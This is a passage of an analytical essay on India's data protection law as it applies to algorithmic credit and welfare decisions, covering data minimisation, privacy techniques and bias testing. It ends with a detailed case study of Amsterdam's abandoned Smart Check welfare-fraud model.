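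The startup exemption is hard to justify for lenders. A small exempted app would not have to check the accuracy of the shopkeeper's data before using it to refuse a loan, and it is less likely than a large bank to have good checks of its own. The government can avoid this by not exempting firms that make decisions about credit or work.

AI developers gain most from the exemption for public data, because they train models on text from the web. But the exemption depends on who published the data. A photograph of a shopkeeper falls outside the Act if the shopkeeper posted it publicly, but not if a friend did. Software that collects millions of pages usually cannot determine who posted what.

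A bank might also argue that training a credit model is statistical work, because the bank uses past borrowers' records to find patterns and then makes decisions about other people. On that reading, the Act would not apply to the training data as long as the bank never used those records to judge the same borrowers again. Many borrowers come back for another loan, so the bank would have to keep the training data strictly separate. The Board, once it has members, will have to decide whether the exemption covers this use.

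### Algorithm checks, and the missing right to a human decision

The central government can classify an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary" based on the volume and sensitivity of its data or the risk to people's rights. The organisation must then appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Every year it must assess the impact of its processing and send the significant findings to the Board. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes a later government order on the audit duty.

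Rule 13 also requires these organisations to check that their "algorithmic software" is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, but only for listed activities such as hosting, displaying, storing and sharing data. The list doesn't include scoring people or making decisions about them, or the general word "use", which is in the Act's definition of processing. A bank could therefore check the software that stores loan applications but not the model that rejects them. Adding "use" to the list would extend the check to such models.

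The Act has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so it gives a person refused a loan by software alone no right to a human review or an explanation. They can ask the lender for a summary of their data and what it did with it, and have errors corrected. If the lender does not respond properly, they can complain to the lender, which may take up to 90 days to reply, and then to the Board, which has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend that period. Correcting one entry could therefore take nine months or longer, by which time the applicant may no longer have a use for the loan.

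Even these rights apply only against an organisation to which the person gave consent. The Act allows a welfare department to take a claimant's data from another department's register without consent, if the central government has listed that register. Someone in Bismillah Bee's position may therefore have no right under the Act to see or correct the record that led to the loss of their rations. The Rules require the department to tell claimants that it is using their data and to make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, but these duties do not clearly give claimants a right.

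### Measuring what a model needs

Testing can partly show whether a model needs a piece of data. A bank can remove the data, retrain the model and see how much worse it performs.

Biega and colleagues did this with film recommendations. They took about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. For 30 per cent of these people, they hid most of the ratings from the recommendation software. One of their two methods uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how someone will rate a film. Its typical error was 0.915 stars with all the available ratings, 0.963 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, and 1.062 with a single rating. Using 15 ratings, fewer than a third of those available for a typical person, therefore increased the error by only about 5 per cent.

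The choice of ratings also affected the error. Seven ratings of the most frequently rated films gave an error of 0.966, almost the same as 15 ratings chosen at random. An organisation that considers only how much data it needs, and not which data, may therefore collect more than necessary.

A bank can apply the same method to a credit model by removing inputs one at a time until performance falls by more than it will accept. It has to be careful with inputs that contain overlapping information. Removing either monthly income or average bank balance might not affect performance, because the model can rely on the other, but removing both might make the model unusable.

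The method can show that data was unnecessary only after somebody has collected it. In the film experiment, the software kept the full ratings of the other 70 per cent of people. A bank could limit unnecessary collection by testing a new input on a few thousand volunteers before asking every applicant for it.

Divya Shanmugam and colleagues addressed the number of records instead. In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) they proposed estimating a learning curve, which shows how a model's error falls as the data grows, and updating it while data comes in. The organisation stops collecting when the curve shows that more records would bring too little improvement. Suppose a credit model's error with *n* records is:

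error = 0.10 + 0.5 / √n

The 0.10 remains however much data the bank collects, because it reflects things that cannot be predicted from the inputs, such as a future illness. The error is 10.5 per cent with 10,000 records and 10.25 per cent with 40,000, so quadrupling the data reduces it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The bank can use a stopping rule to decide how much data to collect. Suppose it stops when another 10,000 records would reduce the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. It would go from 10,000 records to 20,000, which reduces the error by 0.15 points, and then stop, because the next 10,000 would reduce it by only 0.06. The curve cannot show whether 0.1 is the right threshold. On 100,000 applications a year, 0.1 points is 100 fewer mistakes, and a bank, a regulator and a refused borrower may value those differently. A regulator could at least ask the bank to write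 down its threshold before the bank sees the results.

### Losses that an average hides

Biega and colleagues distinguish global from per-user data minimisation. In both, an organisation collects as little data as possible, but global minimisation keeps the average loss of quality below a limit, while per-user minimisation keeps each person's loss below it. They found that the average loss could be small even when the loss for some people was substantial.

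Suppose a bank considers dropping rent payments from its credit model. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,500 have a credit history, and the model's error rate for them stays at 10 per cent. For the 500 without one, rent is the best evidence available, and dropping it doubles the error rate from 12 to 24 per cent. The average across all applicants rises from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent. A bank that accepts a rise of up to one percentage point in average error would drop the data and conclude that rent payments were unnecessary.

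Learning curves can mislead in the same way. If a group makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 records, the model has only 200 examples of it. If the model learned about the group only from those examples and followed the curve above, its error for the group would be 13.5 per cent. With 40,000 records, it would have 800 examples and an error of 11.8 per cent. The extra data would reduce the group's error by 1.8 points and the average error by 0.25. The bank could get the same improvement for the group by adding 600 records from the group itself instead of 30,000 overall, but it has to know who belongs to the group.

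A bank should therefore report both the average loss and the loss for each group it can identify. Per-user minimisation is fairer in principle but very difficult for credit, because a bank sees each borrower repay or default only once and so cannot measure an individual's error rate.

### Federated learning, differential privacy and DEPA

Technical methods can reduce how far data travels or how much a model reveals. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Suppose two co-operative banks want a shared credit model. Each trains it on its own borrowers and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. If the bank with 1,000 loans arrives at a weight of 0.8 for missed payments and the bank with 3,000 arrives at 0.4, the server averages them in proportion to the loans:

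(1,000 × 0.8 + 3,000 × 0.4) / 4,000 = 0.5

Both banks continue training from 0.5 and repeat the process many times. The records stay where they were, although an attacker who sees the updates can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records. The method limits what the banks share, but each bank still collects as much data as before.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about one person from a result. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S:

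P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 0.5, including the shopkeeper's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. To publish a count of defaulters at that level, a bank would add noise that averages about two people in either direction. That noise barely changes the count in a district with 400 defaulters, but it is a third of the total in a group with six. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same pattern in model training, where differential privacy reduced accuracy more for groups with few examples.

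The government's 2025 guidelines support privacy-enhancing methods but say these methods can reduce a model's performance. If small groups bear most of that loss, a developer should measure it separately for them before choosing the privacy parameter ε.

India has developed its own framework for sharing data by consent, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). In the example in the Rules, a bank asks a customer for a bank statement through a consent manager, and the customer tells their existing bank to send it. The consent manager must not be able to read the statement, but it keeps a record of the consent for at least seven years. It also owes its duties to the customer, whereas the consent tools on European websites, as Rijo points out, serve the companies that install them.

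For the shopkeeper, this would replace a box of paper statements or a password handed to an app. It could also lead lenders to ask for more data, because few will ask for only three months of statements when two years take one tap to send. The legal rule limiting collection to necessary data therefore matters more as sharing gets easier.

A version of DEPA for AI training applies similar ideas to large datasets. A developer trains its model on de-identified records inside a clean room, a secure computing environment, under an electronic contract that sets the purpose. Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal. Misuse is much harder because the developer never takes the records away, but it still has to justify needing them.

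### Audit logs and the one-year rule

To reconstruct a refusal, a bank has to keep the applicant's data after the decision, when the original purpose has arguably ended. The Rules resolve part of this conflict by requiring organisations to keep personal data and the logs of its processing for at least a year, then erase them unless another law or a government notification requires longer. According to Mondaq's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 Highlights*, this requirement is new in the final version and applies even after someone deletes their account. The shopkeeper complained after six months, when the bank would still be required to have the data.

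The requirement was designed for the government rather than the shopkeeper. Its listed purposes are the state's use of data for security and legal functions, and the government's assessment of which organisations to class as significant. The government can demand the data and, in security cases, forbid the company to tell the person, while the shopkeeper can obtain only a summary. The same logs would also help the people whose data they contain if the purposes included complaints and independent audits.

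A lender can reduce the conflict by separating the log from its working data. It could store the inputs, model version, score and decision under a code, and have a different team hold the key that links codes to names. After the year it could delete the individual entries but keep approval rates by district and month, which are usually no longer personal data. This would not help a family that took four years to get an answer, as Bee's did, so an organisation should also keep any file under dispute.

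### Bias tests without a record of caste

Testing a credit model for bias against Dalits or Muslims requires data on caste and religion. EU law now permits developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

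The Indian Act has no special category for sensitive data, so caste gets the same protection as a phone number. Caste is not necessary for assessing a loan, so consent to the assessment would not cover it. A bank could state bias testing as a separate purpose and ask for separate consent. It might not need that consent, because the research exemption could apply to a bias test, which is statistical and involves no decision about a particular person. In that case, Indian law would permit the test more easily than EU law does, but with fewer safeguards against using the data for another purpose.

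Guessing caste or religion from surnames avoids having to ask applicants, but it makes discrimination look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of 1,000 applicants from one group and 40 per cent of 1,000 from another, and the surname method classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. The people it assigns to the first group include 200 from the second, so the first group's approval rate appears to be 56 per cent and, by the same error, the second group's appears to be 44 per cent. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20, and the impact ratio (the lower approval rate divided by the higher) is 0.79 instead of 0.67.

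Asking a sample is better. True answers from those 2,000 applicants would be enough to measure the gap to within about four percentage points, even if the bank had a million customers. An outside auditor could collect the answers, match them to the decisions, report the rates and delete the data, so that no loan officer saw anyone's caste. Some people would decline to answer, and the auditor should report how many.

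### Explanations that reveal other people's data

Explaining a decision to one person can disclose data about another. If a bank justifies a refusal by showing a similar past borrower who defaulted, and that borrower was a 52-year-old pharmacist in a village of 900 people, an applicant from the village will probably know who it was. In 2021 Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that some explanations that rank a model's inputs by importance can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If, for example, the bank trained the model only on people who had fallen behind on payments, the attacker would learn that this person had fallen behind too.

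A points table reveals little about any one borrower, because each number summarises thousands of them. A counterfactual explanation is also fairly safe if the bank creates the changed application rather than copying a real one. The risk is greatest for models that compare each applicant directly with past cases, and a bank that uses one should limit how many explanations one person can request.

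Mistaken identity causes a more ordinary version of the problem. The software linked Bee's husband to a stranger's car. The department could have told Bee the car's make and part of its registration number, which would have let her dispute the match without learning the owner's name and address.

### When more data helps people get credit

Data minimisation can also keep people from getting credit. The Reserve Bank's governor argued in August that AI could make more Indians bankable, but people who have never borrowed have no credit history, so lenders have to judge them on other data, such as bank statements, utility bills or digital payments.

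Suppose 100 first-time borrowers apply to a bank that lends only to people with less than a 15 per cent risk of default. Without more data, the bank knows only that 20 per cent of similar borrowers default, so it refuses them all. Their bank statements show that 60 of them have a 10 per cent risk and 40 have a 35 per cent risk, so with the statements the bank can lend to the 60. A rule that kept the statements from the bank would have protected the privacy of those 60 borrowers but left them without loans.

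The argument justifies collecting the statements, but not everything else a lender might want. Suppose adding phone contacts let the bank approve 62 of 100 applicants instead of 60. If each applicant had 300 contacts, the bank would collect up to 30,000 entries about people who never asked for a loan, in order to make two more loans. The Reserve Bank's ban on reading contacts is right even if the contacts improve the model slightly.

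Consent is also weakest among these applicants, because people whom no other lender will accept can hardly refuse a request for data. A lender could ask for the extra data only from applicants it would otherwise refuse, tell them what it will look for, and let them choose what to provide, for example six months of bank statements or a year of electricity bills. It could delete the documents once the period for complaints had passed and keep only the few figures that the model used. Applicants with a long record of repaid loans would not have to provide any extra data.

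## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model built to meet the requirements

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and get better at choosing which ones. Its welfare department began developing a model for this, called Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to meet all four requirements. The department tested the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

The city was cautious because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

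Much of what is known about Smart Check comes from a June 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the measurements.

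### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and the applicant may wait longer for money. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city predicted that it would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Debt was the main concern, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

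The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model like those that did well on FICO's credit data. In training, the software takes one feature at a time, makes a small correction to its predictions, moves on to the next feature, and goes round many times. The corrections for each feature add up to a curve of points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts at −0.2, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.3, modest savings take off 0.1 and three registered addresses add 0.4. The total is 0.4, which the model converts to a score between 0 and 1:

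1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60

The city's threshold was 0.56, so the model would flag this application. A caseworker could see that the addresses raised the score above the threshold, since it would be 0.50 without them.

Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, object that the model is still partly a black box, because complex statistics determine the points for each feature. An applicant could learn that having three addresses added 0.4, but not why it should count against anyone. They also found no explanation of why the city had not considered simple written rules. This complaint is fair, because the city could easily have tested a short list of rules alongside the model.

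Smart Check used 15 features, mostly about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The team took the data from the population register and the application, which both contain the citizen service number, so the city did not have to match people by name as Telangana did. The team still needed applicants' gender and nationality to test the model for bias.

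The model could flag an application for investigation but could not refuse it. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff received training and written instructions on automation bias. They could also send unflagged applications to the investigators, which let them catch cases the model missed as well as its false alarms.

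The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021 the team presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, and removed age and other features after its criticism. The Participation Council still advised the city to stop in March 2022. The city went ahead and told the elected city council about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

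### Bias in the first model, and the reweighting

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The table compares its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

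| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

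Judging by the figures, the people who labelled the applications thought about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones needed investigation. When groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot score equally for both on every measure of bias. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that less bias on one measure always means more on another.

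To reduce the bias, the team reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and past investigators found problems with 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. A common method gives each case the weight that would make the two groups equal:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
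|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

With the new weights, half of each group counts as having a problem. If non-Western applicants more often have several addresses, the model becomes less likely to treat several addresses as a warning sign. This is an improvement if the original difference between the groups came from prejudiced investigators. If it came from real mistakes in the applications, perhaps because the forms are harder for people who grew up elsewhere, the new weights make the model less accurate.

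In the city's tests, the method almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this disparity, which the city had never tested for, grew after the correction.

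### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's bias. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the investigations were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

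Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which fits the unusual training data. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of applications that need investigation and 30 per cent of those that do not. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigation, 300 of the model's 450 flags are correct. If only 100 do, 60 of its 330 flags are correct. A higher threshold would have reduced flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The model's transparency did not help much with that question, because its curves show how many points each feature adds, not whose applications it gets wrong.

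The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance can both be right only if they are based on different counts, such as the model's flags in one and full investigations in the other. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code, while the summary gives no figures.

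The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because the pilot may have found a worrying difference but been too small to rule out chance. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

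Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

The city estimates that it spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. If the predicted savings had been real, they would have covered the model's cost in under three months.

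### Whether the safeguards worked

On one reading, Amsterdam did what a responsible government should. It tested the model before it could harm anyone, found bias, tried to correct it, measured the result on a limited number of live cases and stopped. Telangana, by contrast, had used Samagra Vedika for years before a court ordered it to check the results. Amsterdam also allowed outside scrutiny, handing over the code and documents at once when Lighthouse Reports asked for them in January 2023.

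European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the real data itself and sent them only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier case. Other governments could copy this arrangement to allow audits without giving auditors personal data. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, although they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. A more serious weakness was that the city had not kept good enough records to reproduce its own results. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not quite match those it had published.

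The evidence mostly supports this reading on measurement and openness, but less so on human oversight. Employees were supposed to check each flag before an investigation began, yet the number of investigations rose, and the uneven treatment of women and men came to light through statistics rather than through these checks. The pilot also did some harm, since some of the people wrongly flagged were real applicants waiting for money.

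The pilot also missed an opportunity to compare the model with caseworkers. The model fully replaced their first look at applications, so the city had no applications from the same months screened the old way. The city could see that the model wrongly flagged more women than men, but not whether caseworkers would have done the same.

### The objection to the purpose

Members of the Participation Council thought no test result could justify the project. Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said everyone on the council was against it. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, so processing everybody's data to find them was disproportionate.

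That argument is weaker than it looks. The model was meant to flag incorrect applications, including those with honest mistakes, so the share it could usefully find was probably higher than 3 per cent. Caseworkers would also have read every application with or without the model. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but was far more intrusive.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a better case. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that the city would struggle to notice. The result for parents supports his warning. Dividing applicants by sex, three nationality groups, three age bands and whether they had children would have produced 36 groups with an average of 44 pilot applications each, too few to measure a difference reliably. However,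 caseworkers may be unfair to the same small groups, and their decisions are no easier to test.

De Zwart also told the city that it had not shown the algorithm to be useful enough to justify the risk. The pilot proved him right, since the investigations it led to were hardly better targeted than before. If the model had halved the number of needless investigations, his objection would have been much weaker. The Participation Council would presumably still have objected, because its view rests on how a government should treat people who ask for help, which a pilot cannot settle.

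Better procedures may not gain such people's trust. A study of benefit recipients' views, described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. Distrust is a problem even if a system is fair, particularly if it stops people from applying. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not claimed it. That system would also make mistakes, but they would lead to unnecessary letters instead of investigations.

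### The caseworkers' own bias

When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it knew to be biased. While developing the model, the team had also tested the old process and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the cancellation difficult for this reason and described it as "a bit like no decision".

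This criticism is largely correct. The city tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, but did not require them to pass. Groot Wassink wanted certainty that the model would not discriminate, which no caseworker could offer. A higher standard for the model is justified because it applies the same error to every applicant, and because officials can "hide themselves behind digital walls", as Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association put it. But that does not justify having no standard for caseworkers.

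For a fair comparison, the city would have had to assign applications at random to the model or to caseworkers. If 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women were wrongly flagged, the city would need about 6,400 applications in each group of the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is four times the size of the pilot, so de Koning's request for another year was reasonable. The city could have protected applicants by running the model in the background, as it had in the earlier test.

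The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council from around mid-2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether because everybody has it. A second person checks each decision on an application. Groot Wassink also announced a pilot of random checks, in addition to the checks that staff start because something looks suspicious.

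Random checks are a good way to find out whether caseworkers are biased, because ordinary investigations reveal mistakes only among people caseworkers already suspect. If random checks found problems in 10 per cent of applications from both women and men, but caseworkers were twice as likely to send women to the investigators, the applications could hardly explain the difference. If the city had started such checks in 2019, it could also have trained Smart Check on cases chosen at random rather than by caseworkers.
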